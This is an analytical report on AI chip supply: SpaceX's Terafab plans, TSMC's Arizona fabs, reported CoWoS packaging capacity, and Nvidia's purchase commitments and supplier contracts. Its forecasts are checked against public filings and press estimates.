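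SpaceX hasn't decided whether to build the rest. In its state application, reproduced in the Texas Comptroller's *Recommendation for Approval for Limitation on Taxable Value of Property* (2026), SpaceX says it would finish each phase before deciding whether to start another. The application for the second phase, SpaceX's *Project Description*, estimates $23.8 billion of spending in one of the two school districts involved. It also covers land with houses and barns that SpaceX would probably demolish "if acquired". By August, SpaceX controlled more than 5,200 hectares in the area, according to Infobae's *SpaceX generará su propia energía con gas natural para Terafab* (2026).

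The commitments in the table below come from Infobae's and Jalopnik's reports on the county tax deal and from the Texas Comptroller's document. The companies made the projections themselves.

| | Committed in return for tax breaks | Projected |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | At least $5 billion before 2030 | $16.8 billion in the first phase; $55–119 billion in all |
| Jobs | 1,800 before 2035 for the county; 10 under one first-phase school-tax agreement | 3,000 in the first phase |
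| Payments to the county | $10 million at the start, then $20 million a year for 35 years | |
| Completion | | First phase by the end of 2028 |
| Technology | | Processes more advanced than 2 nm |
| Output | | More than 1 terawatt of computing power a year |

Even the commitments are only conditions for receiving tax breaks and create no general obligation to build a working fab. SpaceX could meet the investment condition by spending less than a third of what it has announced for the first phase. In May, SpaceX told prospective shareholders that it had only a "general framework" with its partners, Tesla and Intel, and that later steps would need separate agreements.

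The output goal is far beyond what the announced money would buy. The goal is a terawatt, measured by the electrical power that a year's production of chips would use. Nvidia's B200 draws about a kilowatt, so a terawatt would run a billion of them, roughly 135 times the 7.4 million GPUs that UBS expected Nvidia to make in 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that a 2 nm-class fab producing 20,000 wafers per month costs $25–35 billion. At that rate, $16.8 billion would pay for a capacity of 10,000–13,000 wafers per month. If each wafer gave about 14 working B200-sized chips, as the earlier yield assumptions imply, the first phase would make about 2 million chips a year, which would draw about 2 gigawatts, or 0.2% of the goal.

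The same calculation for the full $119 billion gives 12–16 gigawatts a year, still less than 2% of a terawatt. Even this is an overestimate, because the budget has to cover memory and packaging as well as logic. Reuters' *SpaceX files plan for $55 billion Terafab chip facility in Texas* (2026) noted that analysts already thought Musk's target would need far more investment. The terawatt is best read as an ambition with no date, and forecasts of computing power shouldn't include it.

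SpaceX and Tesla say there would be two main types of chip: one to run Tesla's Optimus robots and Cybercab driverless taxis, and one for data centres that SpaceX wants to put in space. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* describes the planned chips as inference processors made only for Musk's companies. If so, Terafab would add little to the computing power available for training models on the ground. But Musk's AI developer xAI, now part of SpaceX, also belongs to the consortium, and Musk has spoken more broadly of making AI chips "for use on Earth and in space".

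It isn't settled who will supply the manufacturing expertise. The first phase was due to use Intel's 14A process, but in October Musk confirmed talks with TSMC. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said TSMC would have to run any such fab itself. Musk rejected this and insisted his companies would build and operate the plant, although he did not rule out TSMC renting part of it, according to Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026). SpaceX and Tesla have never run a leading-edge fab, so the choice of operator could affect the production date as much as the pace of construction.

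Reports conflict on whether construction of Terafab has begun. Origo cites figures from Dodge Construction Network, which tracks building projects, that count Terafab's first phase as the largest non-residential project to start in the United States in October 2026. But in early December, KXXV's *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* reported, despite its headline, that county officials were still reviewing permits and described the process as a step towards breaking ground. The construction window had opened on 1 December. SpaceX had also applied to set up a concrete plant near the site, which suggests that it intended to pour foundations soon.

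Power and tools were further behind. In August, a SpaceX manager said the company would build its own gas power stations and batteries for Terafab, but in November it was still exploring a gas plant near Houston. By May, SpaceX and Tesla had asked Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron and Lam Research about equipment, and Musk had spoken to ASML's chief executive, but these enquiries were not orders. By December, Terafab had therefore probably got no further than site preparation, with no shell and no confirmed tool deliveries.

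Observers can check progress against the state application, which covers $10.3 billion of first-phase spending in one school district. SpaceX estimated that its taxable property there would be worth $109 million in 2027, $2.6 billion in 2028 and $6.6 billion in 2029. Satellite images should show a large building well before 2029. It should be much smaller than the 100 million square feet in the announcement, since Infobae puts the first phase at about a tenth of that.

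### TSMC in Arizona

Only the first of TSMC's fabs in Phoenix was adding to the world's supply of chips in July 2026. It had reached volume production of 4 nm chips in late 2024, and the second was due to follow in 2027. At that time, TSMC planned to start moving tools into the third in September 2027 and had begun preparing the site for the fourth. It was due to break ground on a fifth phase on 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase; Second Fab Targets 2027 3-Nanometer Output* (2026). The News International's *Trump set to launch major TSMC expansion* (2026) gives the planned investment as $265 billion.

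Counting chips from an American fab as computing power in the United States means guessing where they will be used. TSMC's own advanced packaging lines have all been in Taiwan, so it has flown wafers there from Arizona (TecnoAndroid, 2026). Nvidia and Apple both receive chips from the Arizona fab, and in April 2026 much of its output was still going to Taiwan for packaging. A processor made in Phoenix might be packaged with its memory in Taiwan and then go to a server factory in a third country.

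TSMC plans to close part of this gap. In January 2026 it said it had applied for permits for its first packaging plant in Arizona, and by April it had started construction. It aims to offer CoWoS and vertical chip stacking there before 2029. Amkor, an American packaging company, hopes to finish its plant by mid-2027 and start production in early 2028. 聯合新聞網's *台積電首揭亞利桑那州先進封裝廠2029啟用 為海外首座先進封裝廠* predicts that Amkor and SPIL, a Taiwanese packager that is also building in Arizona, will set up lines for the final step of CoWoS, which attaches the assembled dies to the package substrate. TSMC could then concentrate on the earlier step and leave the final one to them.

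Until those plants open, extra wafers from Arizona will compete for the same packaging lines as wafers from Taiwan, so they may not add to the number of finished AI chips. Packaging in Arizona would remove that obstacle and keep more chips in one country for longer. Their owner could still install them anywhere export rules allow.

### Fabs that slipped or shrank

The target date in an announcement can be wrong by years. The table compares the original dates for four fabs with what the companies did later.

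| Fab | First target for production | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 2024 | TSMC postponed it to 2025, then began volume production in late 2024 |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | 2026 | TSMC moved it to 2028, then brought it forward to 2027 |
| Intel, Ohio, first fab | 2025 | In February 2025, Intel moved it to 2030 or 2031 |
| Intel, Magdeburg, Germany | 2027 | Intel cancelled the project in July 2025 |

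A forecaster adding up announced fabs in early 2022 would have counted output from Intel's Ohio site starting in 2025. In early 2025, production there was still expected to be at least five years away. Intel had already begun construction, so even that wasn't a reliable sign that the fab would open on schedule.

Demand explains much of the difference between the two companies. Intel slowed its expansion while it was short of money and outside customers. TSMC accelerated its second Arizona fab because American customers wanted chips sooner, as The Tribune's *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027* reports. TSMC declined to set a date for its second fab in Japan and said the schedule would depend on customers and the market. A forecast should therefore give more weight to projects with committed buyers and treat other announced dates as close to the earliest plausible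 ones. Once tools start arriving, the schedule is more often uncertain by quarters than by years.

Tax rules can also distort construction start dates. A federal credit returns 35% of qualifying spending on a chip factory, but only if construction technically begins before the end of 2026. The deadline gave companies a reason to start work that December even if they were in no hurry to produce chips. The fifth phase in Arizona and the opening of Terafab's construction window both fall in that month, so neither date is good evidence of when wafers will appear.

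### Why a finished fab doesn't reveal its share of AI chips

A fab that makes AI processors can make phone processors with the same tools. Each chip design needs its own set of masks, the patterned plates that lithography machines use to print each layer. The operator can change products by swapping masks, without altering the building or buying new equipment. TSMC's application for its possible Texas site lists the types of tools it would install, but not the number of EUV machines, the wafer capacity or the customers.

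Nothing visible from outside TSMC's first Arizona fab would show whether it was making phone chips or AI chips. The fab supplies Apple with 100 million chips a year, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026), and its 4 nm process belongs to the same family that Nvidia uses for Blackwell. If Apple's chips measure about 100 mm², a typical size for a phone processor, around 600 fit on a wafer and the order takes roughly 167,000 wafers a year. The same number of wafers could supply about 2.4 million B200s.

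Owners' descriptions aren't a reliable substitute. When Texas Instruments opened its Sherman fab, its chief executive said the company's chips would help data centres meet the demand for AI, but those chips are supporting components for the processors that do the computing. Wei has described the Arizona campus as serving phones, AI and high-performance computing without saying how much of its output goes to each. A fab with a single owner and one kind of product, which is how SpaceX and Tesla describe Terafab, would be easier to interpret, unless the owner rented part of it to a foundry with other customers.

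## Press and broker reports of packaging capacity

TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity. The closest it came in 2026 was a forecast in May that CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80% a year between 2022 and 2027, according to TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026). That rate alone doesn't give the capacity in 2027, because TSMC hasn't published the 2022 figure either. Growth of 80% a year multiplies capacity about 19 times over five years, so 170,000, 200,000 or 220,000 wafers per month in 2027 would imply about 9,000, 10,600 or 11,600 in 2022. Outsiders get their figures in wafers per month from equipment makers, brokers and trade papers.

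### How the figures arise

Many of the figures originate with the companies that sell TSMC its packaging tools, because TSMC has to tell them well in advance how many machines it expects to need. In October 2024, TechPowerUp relayed a report from the Taiwanese site MoneyDJ that TSMC had already given toolmakers its requirements for 2026. Early in 2026, TSMC gave them an estimate for all of 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *傳2027年CoWoS月產能至少20萬片 設備廠苦等台積訂單分配完畢* (2026). A supplier that knows how many wafers its machine can handle can use such an estimate to roughly calculate TSMC's capacity.

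Brokers ask the same suppliers. Morgan Stanley raised its forecast in March 2026 after talking to TSMC's equipment and chemical suppliers, according to 聯合新聞網's *近2個月首家調高外資 大摩1原因上調台積電目標價至2288元*. KGI's *Further upside for CoWoS capacity expansion* (2026) cites only "our checks" as its source.

Other outlets then repeat the numbers. Chinese investors got DIGITIMES's July figures from a news agency's summary, which 东方财富网 republished as *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026). AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) took its figures of 130,000 wafers per month for 2026 and 260,000 for 2028 from Taiwan's TechNews, and an Italian site credits the same figures to the Taiwanese press. TrendForce's June item cites Economic Daily News, which cites unnamed investors. Four reports of the 130,000 figure may therefore all come from one supplier's remark. Epoch AI's total for packaging capacity also relies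 on such reports, so it can't be used to confirm them.

Two October 2026 articles on TSMC's reported plan to raise CoWoS prices by up to 20% give different capacity figures. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, using TrendForce, gives over 106,000 wafers per month in 2026 and 227,000 in 2027. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?*, using China Times, gives over 130,000 in 2026 and 200,000 in 2027. The lower 2026 figure might be an average for the year, but neither article explains the basis for its figures.

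### Estimates for the end of 2026 and 2027

The earliest estimate in the table comes from an undated Webull summary of a Morgan Stanley note. It probably predates November 2025, when the bank raised a later forecast of 100,000, according to iTiger's *Morgan Stanley Raises TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Forecast*. 聯合新聞網's *AI 加速器需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預期* gives an estimate from an investment adviser owned by a life-insurance group, which the adviser apparently revised in 聯合新聞網's *TPU、AWS 需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預估*. The other new entries are Mizuho's forecast, from TechNews's *對手看不到車尾燈* (2026); an unnamed American broker's forecast, from 高's *台積電本月法說受矚目 美系外資先喊目標價3000元*; and DIGITIMES's latest forecast, from 聯合新聞網's *研調估2027半導體產值破2兆美元 台積電市占衝71.3%*.

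Figures are in thousands of wafers per month. Some sources name only the year, and the table treats those as year-end figures.

| Published | Estimate | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably 2025 | Morgan Stanley, on Webull | 90–95 | |
| November 2025 | Morgan Stanley, on iTiger | 120–130, raised from 100 | |
| February 2026 | Insurer's adviser, in 聯合新聞網 | 140 | 170 |
| March 2026 | KGI | | 170, raised from 155 |
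| March 2026 | Morgan Stanley, in 聯合新聞網 | 120 | 165 |
| June 2026 | Economic Daily News, via TrendForce | 120–140 | |
| June 2026 | Insurer's adviser, in 聯合新聞網 | | 180, raised from 170 |
| July 2026 | Mizuho, in TechNews | 140, raised from 120 | |
| July 2026 | Equipment makers, via 东方财富网 | Over 130, against a plan of 110 | About 200; optimists 240–260 |
| July 2026 | American broker, via 高 | | 280, raised from 250 (wider definition) |
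| October 2026 | TrendForce, via Tom's Hardware | Over 106 | 227 |
| October 2026 | China Times, via Asianet Newsable | Over 130 | 200 |
| About December 2026 | DIGITIMES, in 聯合新聞網 | | 220 |

The American broker's figure of 280,000 isn't comparable with the others because it includes WMCM, a related packaging method. Apple planned to use WMCM for its A20 phone processor, and DIGITIMES expected this to add to demand for the chip-on-wafer step of packaging.

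Every explicit revision in the table is upward, and some followed changes in TSMC's plans. Morgan Stanley's November increase came after Nvidia sought more 3 nm wafers for Rubin, which would also need packaging. Mizuho cited demand for server processors. A TSMC executive said that by July the company's expected need for chipmaking equipment of all kinds had reached 1.9 times its original estimate. An equipment maker's accurate January report of TSMC's plan could therefore have been far too low by the summer.

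The figures for the end of 2027 are still plans. In July 2026, TSMC hadn't yet divided its equipment orders among suppliers. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, put the wait for tools at seven to nine months or more, so a tool ordered after May 2027 would probably arrive too late to add to that year's capacity.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

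In October 2024, MoneyDJ's sources expected 80,000 wafers per month in 2025. Later estimates for the end of that year range from 65,000 to 75,000, so the forecast was 7% to 23% too high. If TSMC does finish 2026 at 130,000, Morgan Stanley's early figure of 90,000–95,000 for that year was about 30% too low, and TSMC's own reported plan of 110,000 was 15% too low.

Two years are too few to establish a typical error. To cover both, a forecaster would have had to allow for capacity as much as 19% below the forecast or 44% above it. The later estimates come from the same circle of suppliers and analysts as the forecasts, so they show how opinion changed. TSMC has published nothing that would show which estimates were right.

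### Year-end capacity and a year's output

Multiplying year-end monthly capacity by twelve overstates the year's output when capacity is growing. TSMC ended 2025 at about 70,000 wafers per month, which would make 840,000 in a year. Epoch's figures imply a total supply of about 645,000 for 2025, because the year began at less than 40,000 per month. For 2026, a steady rise from 70,000 to 130,000 wafers per month would average 100,000 and total 1.2 million for the year, while multiplying the year-end figure by twelve would give 1.56 million.

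A monthly average for the year is easy to confuse with a monthly rate at year-end. In November 2026, DIGITIMES forecast that TSMC's customers would need 2.165 million CoWoS wafers in 2027, an average of 180,000 per month, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. The insurer's adviser also gave 180,000 per month, but for the end of the year. If capacity started 2027 at 130,000 per month and rose steadily to 180,000, the year's total would be 1.86 million wafers, about 300,000 fewer than DIGITIMES expects. DIGITIMES's average is consistent with its own year-end forecast of 220,000 per month if capacity starts the year at about 140,000 and rises steadily.

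Even assuming a steady rise in capacity may overstate output. KGI expected most of the 2027 expansion in the second half, so the extra 15,000 wafers per month it forecast by year-end would add only about 1% to TSMC's revenue that year.

### Who gets the capacity

TSMC usually settles customers' allocations for the following year around June, the insurer's adviser said. Customer shares published before then are largely guesswork. KGI, for example, bases its split on what TSMC can supply, because demand far exceeds it. Allocations can also change later. In September 2026, TSMC was adjusting them as large customers' orders changed (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*).

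Estimates of Nvidia's packaging capacity for 2026 differ widely. In July 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast 595,000 wafers, or 60% of world demand, with 510,000 of them at TSMC (SemiMedia, *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026*, 2025). UBS later forecast 678,000. Zuhair's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* cites a DIGITIMES estimate that Nvidia had booked 800,000–850,000 wafers, more than half of TSMC's capacity. Press reports put Broadcom, which works on Google's TPU, at over 240,000 wafers.

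These bookings are hard to reconcile with the capacity estimates. If TSMC packaged 1.2 million wafers in 2026, Nvidia's bookings would take 67–71% of them and Broadcom's another 20%. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 58.5% in 2025, up from 53.4% in 2024. For Nvidia's 800,000–850,000 wafers to be 58.5% of the 2026 total, TSMC would have had to package about 1.4 million. To reach that total with steady growth from 70,000 per month, it would have needed to end 2026 at around 160,000–170,000 per month, higher than any estimate in the table.

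Epoch's estimate of Nvidia's share is more reliable because it starts with Nvidia's published revenue rather than its orders, but it still depends on reported capacity. If year-end capacity in 2025 was 65,000 rather than 70,000, Nvidia's share would be 61%, and at 75,000 it would be 56%, both well below 67%. Nvidia's share may have risen in 2026, but its bookings may also have included work at other packagers, or more capacity than TSMC could provide.

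Overbooking is a familiar risk in a shortage, because a customer that expects to receive only part of its order has a reason to ask for more. TSMC tries to avoid building for inflated orders. NOWnews's *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意* (2026) reports that its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October 2026 that the company also studies demand from its customers' customers and had sent staff to the United States to inspect cloud companies' data-centre construction and power supply. Outsiders see only the reported bookings, not the results of these checks.

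Orders can also appear at two suppliers. An analyst asked Wei whether TSMC would help customers that had chosen Intel's packaging and then run short. He replied, "yes, we will be", according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*. Adding expected demand at the two companies could therefore count some chips twice. (Signed contracts, where they exist, are better evidence than reported bookings.)

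### Server processors and other packagers

CoWoS wafer volume was a good indicator of AI chip production around the turn of 2025, when four designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity for AI chips. It will be a weaker indicator in 2027 because two server processors, AMD's Venice and Nvidia's Vera, need similar packaging. Server processors increasingly consist of several small dies that need fast connections between them. Morgan Stanley expects processor demand to raise AMD's use of CoWoS in 2027 and reduce Nvidia's share, according to *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026). A larger share for AMD would not necessarily mean it was making more accelerators.

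DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026) reports that server CPU orders are moving to Amkor and to Taiwan's ASE and its subsidiary SPIL, because TSMC's packaging lines are full and it gives accelerators priority. In November, DIGITIMES forecast that demand for CoWoS-like packaging at these companies would reach 466,000 wafers in 2027, 5.5 times the 2026 figure. It expects ASE, including SPIL, to have capacity for 45,000 wafers per month by the end of 2027, and Amkor 20,000.

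Adding all of those wafers to TSMC's would overstate accelerator production, because Venice and Vera account for much of the growth. But other companies also package accelerators, so counting only TSMC would miss some. DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) forecasts shipments of 26 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2027, with TSMC packaging 85.8% of them and other companies packaging the remaining 3.7 million or so.

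Some of these will go to Intel, whose EMIB method connects dies through small silicon bridges inside the package substrate. DIGITIMES expects Amazon to use it for some Trainium3 chips in the first half of 2027 and Google to use it for its TPU v9 in the first half of 2028. EMIB needs no full interposer, so analysts have to convert its capacity into equivalent CoWoS wafers. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* gives Taiwanese estimates for one version, EMIB-T, of 15,000–20,000 equivalent wafers per month in 2027 and 40,000–45,000 in 2028. Combining these with DIGITIMES's year-end figures would give TSMC about 73% of the four companies' advanced packaging capacity at the end of 2027.

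Totals like this can also mix different packaging steps. 譚's *日月光成長加速！旗下矽品CoWoS、CPO背後貴人* cites an unnamed analyst who said Nvidia had asked TSMC to hand the substrate step of CoWoS, which comes last, to SPIL and Amkor, so one chip may use capacity at two companies. Economic Daily News expected outside packagers to add capacity for 50,000–60,000 wafers per month in 2026, but DIGITIMES's forecast implies that ASE and Amkor needed only about 85,000 wafers for the whole year. Capacity that opened late in the year could explain part of the gap. The Economic Daily News figure may also include substrate work on chips already counted in TSMC's output.

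The number of chips on each packaging wafer is falling too. In 2026, TSMC's largest packages covered 5.5 times the area a lithography tool can print at once, and it plans 9.5 times in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*. A wafer holds only four packages of nine times that area, a broker calculated in 聯合新聞網's *外資大幅上修台積電 SoIC 產能 重申正向*, compared with roughly 15 working B200s. DIGITIMES's forecasts for 2027 imply about 10 accelerators per TSMC wafer, partly because some wafers will carry server processors. Capacity in wafers per month could therefore grow much faster than the number of AI chips, although each larger package would supply more computing power.

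## Contracts that reserve or dedicate capacity

Companies usually have to account to investors for a signed contract, whereas reported bookings mostly come from people who aren't accountable for the numbers. What we can infer about future chips from a contract depends on what each side has promised. The table lists types of contract roughly from loosest to tightest, though one deal often combines several.

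| Form | What the parties have promised | What an outsider can infer | Where it usually appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent | To work towards a deal, usually with no duty to buy or sell | The customer, and an ambition rather than an order | Press releases |
| Forecast | Nothing firm; the customer says what it expects to need | A rough quantity and date, which can change within months | Leaks to the press and brokers |
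| Purchase obligation | The customer will buy, or pay a cost for cancelling | Spending by year, but rarely the supplier or product | Notes to the customer's accounts |
| Prepayment | The customer has already paid part of the price | The sum, and often the supplier and site | Press releases; both companies' balance sheets |
| Take-or-pay contract | The customer will pay for a minimum volume even if it takes less | A floor under the supplier's income | Notes to accounts; occasionally the contract itself, without its prices |
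| Dedicated line | The supplier will set equipment aside for one customer | The customer, the site and a start date | Press releases |
| Exclusive use | The supplier will sell the output to nobody else | Who will own the chips | Rarely published |

Purchase obligations, prepayments and take-or-pay terms bind the customer and protect the supplier's income, but a customer can pay and still leave the equipment idle. Dedicated lines and exclusive-use terms, which bind the supplier, show who will get the output, although the customer may not have promised to fill the line. A dedicated line that the customer has helped to pay for is the strongest evidence of future chips.

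Disclosure rules leave gaps too. American companies report large purchase obligations as totals and don't have to name every supplier. South Korean companies must notify the stock exchange of a supply contract that is large relative to their annual revenue, but they can withhold the customer's name.

### Nvidia's purchase obligations

Nvidia's supply and capacity commitments, which had reached $279 billion in July 2026, rose to $390 billion in October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Nvidia also gives the years in which it expects to meet them:

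| Period | Commitments due |
|---|---|
| Rest of fiscal 2027 (to January 2027) | $69 billion |
| Fiscal 2028 (to January 2028) | $203 billion |
| Fiscal 2029 | $92 billion |
| Fiscal 2030 and later | $26 billion |

By October 2026, Nvidia had $203 billion of commitments for fiscal 2028, about as much as its own forecasts suggest it will need for the whole year. It reported revenue of $96.2 billion and $115.8 billion in the second and third quarters of fiscal 2027, and it expects about $130 billion in the fourth. First-quarter revenue must have been between $57 billion, the figure for the third quarter of fiscal 2026, and $96.2 billion, which puts the fiscal 2027 total at roughly $400–440 billion. Nvidia expects revenue to grow by 75% in fiscal 2028, with a gross margin of 72–73%, so the goods it sells that year should cost it about $190–215 billion.

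The schedule drops to $92 billion in fiscal 2029 because Nvidia has signed fewer contracts for that year so far, which doesn't mean it expects to make fewer chips. The schedule is also a poor guide to single quarters. The $69 billion due by January 2027 is nearly twice what the quarter's sales should cost, roughly $37 billion, so Nvidia was probably building up stock or paying in advance for capacity.

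Converting these dollars into a number of chips is much harder. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs roughly $6,400 to make, so $203 billion would cover about 32 million chips. Fubon Research expects Nvidia to supply 8.2 million data-centre GPUs in 2026 and 12.4 million in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*. The midpoint of those forecasts, about 10 million for 2027, is less than a third of 32 million. The simple division doesn't account for the parts Nvidia also has to buy for server processors and networking equipment, or for its newer GPUs containing more memory and silicon than a B200.

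When memory prices rise, the dollar value of a purchase commitment grows faster than the quantity it covers. In August, Manufacturing Dive quoted Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, as saying that memory prices had risen more than the company expected and would go higher in the next year. If a supplier raises its price by 30%, the dollar value of a commitment for the same quantity of memory also rises by 30%.

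Longer contracts inflate the total in a similar way. Commitments grew by 40% between July and October, which Nvidia attributed mainly to multiyear memory agreements. Over the same period, it raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 only from 70% to 75%, which is about 3% more revenue. Most of the extra commitments must therefore reflect higher prices, later years or purchases that Nvidia had already planned but not yet signed for. In June, Nvidia (2026) announced a multiyear partnership with SK Hynix to support the supply of advanced memory, which may explain part of the previous quarter's rise.

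A purchase obligation can also end without producing any chips. The H20 restrictions cost Nvidia $4.5 billion in charges for excess inventory and purchase obligations, according to a summary of its accounts by Game Industry Library (2025). The inventory write-down was $1.9 billion, so much of the rest was presumably for parts that Nvidia had agreed to buy and no longer wanted. Nvidia states in its annual reports that some agreements let it cancel, reschedule or adjust orders before they become firm.

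Only the $390 billion is useful for forecasting chip supply, because some headline totals include commitments unrelated to chip production. Tom's Hardware put all of Nvidia's commitments at $540 billion, which equals the $390 billion plus $32 billion of agreements with cloud companies and $118 billion of guarantees. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* gives $518 billion, including $102 billion for cloud services and data-centre leases.

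### Agreements with seven suppliers

Between July and November 2026, Nvidia announced agreements with seven companies involved in packaging and testing chips. Ibiden, Unimicron, Samsung Electro-Mechanics and Kinsus make substrates, which are parts of the package. KYEC tests finished chips. Amkor and SPIL package chips, and SPIL also makes optical engines, which convert electrical signals to light so that chips can exchange data over fibre.

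The table follows Nvidia (2026) where possible. Details of the October deals come from dpa-AFX's *NVIDIA To Expand Global Manufacturing Capacity To Meet AI Demand* (2026) and Tom's Hardware. A dash means these sources give no separate figure.

| Supplier and site | Money from Nvidia | Planned increase | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| KYEC, testing in the US and Singapore | $1.1 billion advance for the US | Testing capacity doubles from 2026 to 2027 | High-volume work from February 2027 in Singapore and April 2027 in the US |
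| SPIL, optical engines in Taiwan | – | 15 times, then double again | Mid-2027; end of 2028 |
| Unimicron, substrates in Taiwan | – | Part of a 2.5-fold total for substrates over three years | From second quarter of 2027; full by mid-2028 |
| Ibiden, substrates in Japan | Multibillion-dollar advance | Three times the plant's current capacity | From first quarter of 2028 |
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics, substrates in South Korea | – | Upgrades and new factories | – |
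| Kinsus, substrates in Taiwan | – | More than 3.5 times | Production from second half of 2027; target third quarter of 2028 |
| Amkor, packaging in South Korea | $1.3 billion | Interposer capacity up by more than 300% | End of 2028 |
| Amkor, packaging in Arizona | Up to about $1.7 billion | – | – |
| SPIL, packaging in Taiwan | Multibillion-dollar funding | More capacity dedicated to Nvidia | Mid-2029 |

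The Arizona sum is the "nearly $3 billion" that Nvidia gives for both deals minus the value of Amkor's Korean deal. Hsiao (2026) reported in *Amkor, Nvidia widen AI packaging partnership as US capacity expands* that the July agreement included a prepayment for US capacity. The announcement, reproduced by I-Connect007, ties that capacity to Amkor's Arizona plant, where production should start in early 2028.

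The agreements give observers about six months to two and a half years of notice before new capacity comes online. KYEC signed in October 2026 for a testing plant that should be running at high volume in April 2027, while SPIL's dedicated packaging lines aren't due until mid-2029. Most of the new substrate and interposer capacity arrives in 2028. An AI chip can't ship without both a substrate and an interposer, so these deals should add more to Nvidia's output in 2028 than in 2027, even though testing capacity will double first.

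Quantities are much harder to extract, because Nvidia gives multiples without stating current capacity. It says that Kinsus will expand its dedicated capacity "by more than 3.5x over current levels", but not how many substrates Kinsus makes for Nvidia now. The multiple is also ambiguous. If current capacity is 100 units, the new level could be more than 350, which is how Hardwareluxx reads it, or more than 450. The Amkor figure is clearer, since an increase of more than 300% means more than four times current capacity, but it also lacks a baseline.

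Substrate capacity can also grow faster than chip output, because each new generation of GPU needs a larger and thicker substrate, which takes more material and more time on the production line. Nvidia plans to expand substrate capacity 2.5-fold over three years, or 36% a year, while Fubon's forecast for GPUs implies growth of 23% a year. A forecaster who assumed that chip output would grow as fast as substrate capacity would overestimate the number of GPUs, though perhaps not their computing power.

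Nvidia doesn't disclose how much of each supplier's capacity it has reserved. Its $1.1 billion advance to KYEC allows a rough guess, because it equals 79% of the $1.4 billion that KYEC's American plant will cost. Nvidia has probably reserved most of that plant's capacity, but an advance can also pay for future services, so the share reserved may not be 79%. KYEC already does nearly all of Nvidia's chip testing.

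The largest gap in public information is at TSMC. Nvidia's November announcement says that Vera Rubin uses TSMC's 5 nm, 3 nm and CoWoS processes, and a TSMC executive describes how the two companies plan together, but neither gives wafer volumes, so outsiders know more about Nvidia's future substrates than about its future processors. Kinsus, Unimicron and KYEC are listed in Taiwan and publish revenue every month, which will help show whether the suppliers' plans are on schedule. If a new plant fills up, their figures should reflect it within weeks.

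### Contracts without a named customer

In November 2026, Intel announced its first outside customer for its 18A manufacturing process. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, didn't name the customer. Intel's technology chief added that the customer would use 18A-P, a version that had entered risk production in June, according to the Indian newspaper Mint. Neither gave a volume or a delivery date.

That gives little basis for estimating the number of AI chips. Mint mentions Apple, Nvidia and large technology companies that design their own processors as possible customers. Apple would probably want chips for its devices, and an analyst quoted in the article thought that Amazon, Microsoft and Google needed somewhere to make server processors. A forecaster should treat the deal as evidence that one customer trusts Intel's process, and add no accelerators to the total. On the same day, Tan also named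 Microsoft as a customer for Intel's EMIB packaging, but outsiders still don't know the quantity.

In July 2025, Samsung disclosed its largest foundry contract of the year in a filing to the Korea Exchange. The contract was worth 22.8 trillion won ($16.5 billion) and would run until the end of 2033, but Samsung withheld the customer's name. Elon Musk then wrote on X that the customer was Tesla and that Samsung's new factory in Taylor, Texas, would make Tesla's AI6 chip. He called $16.5 billion "the bare minimum" and expected actual output to be several times higher.

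At $20,000 per wafer, the price Epoch assumes for TSMC's 3 nm process, the $16.5 billion in Samsung's filing would buy about 825,000 wafers. Tom's Hardware reports that Samsung is preparing Taylor for volume production in 2027. Over the seven years from then to the end of the contract, the order would average about 10,000 wafers per month. If Musk is right, the average could be 30,000 or more. The contract value should count for more than his prediction, because Samsung had to report it to investors, while he was free to be optimistic. Neither shows how many of the chips would go into data centres, since Tesla also wants them for its cars and robots.

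GlobalFoundries, an American chip manufacturer, signed a contract in October 2026 to sell TSMC silicon interposers for CoWoS. It will make them in Malta, New York. GlobalFoundries says the agreement has an initial term of five years and volume production should begin to increase in the first half of 2028. Jayaprakash of Reuters put the agreement's value at $2 billion.

If GlobalFoundries earns that sum evenly over five years, it will receive $400 million a year. An interposer wafer should cost less than the $17,000 that Epoch assumes for the whole CoWoS process, so the contract should pay for at least 23,500 wafers a year, or about 2,000 per month. If an interposer wafer sold for a quarter of that $17,000, the contract would pay for nearly 8,000 per month. Both amounts are small compared with the roughly 200,000 CoWoS wafers per month that TSMC will reach by the end of 2027, according to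 most recent estimates.

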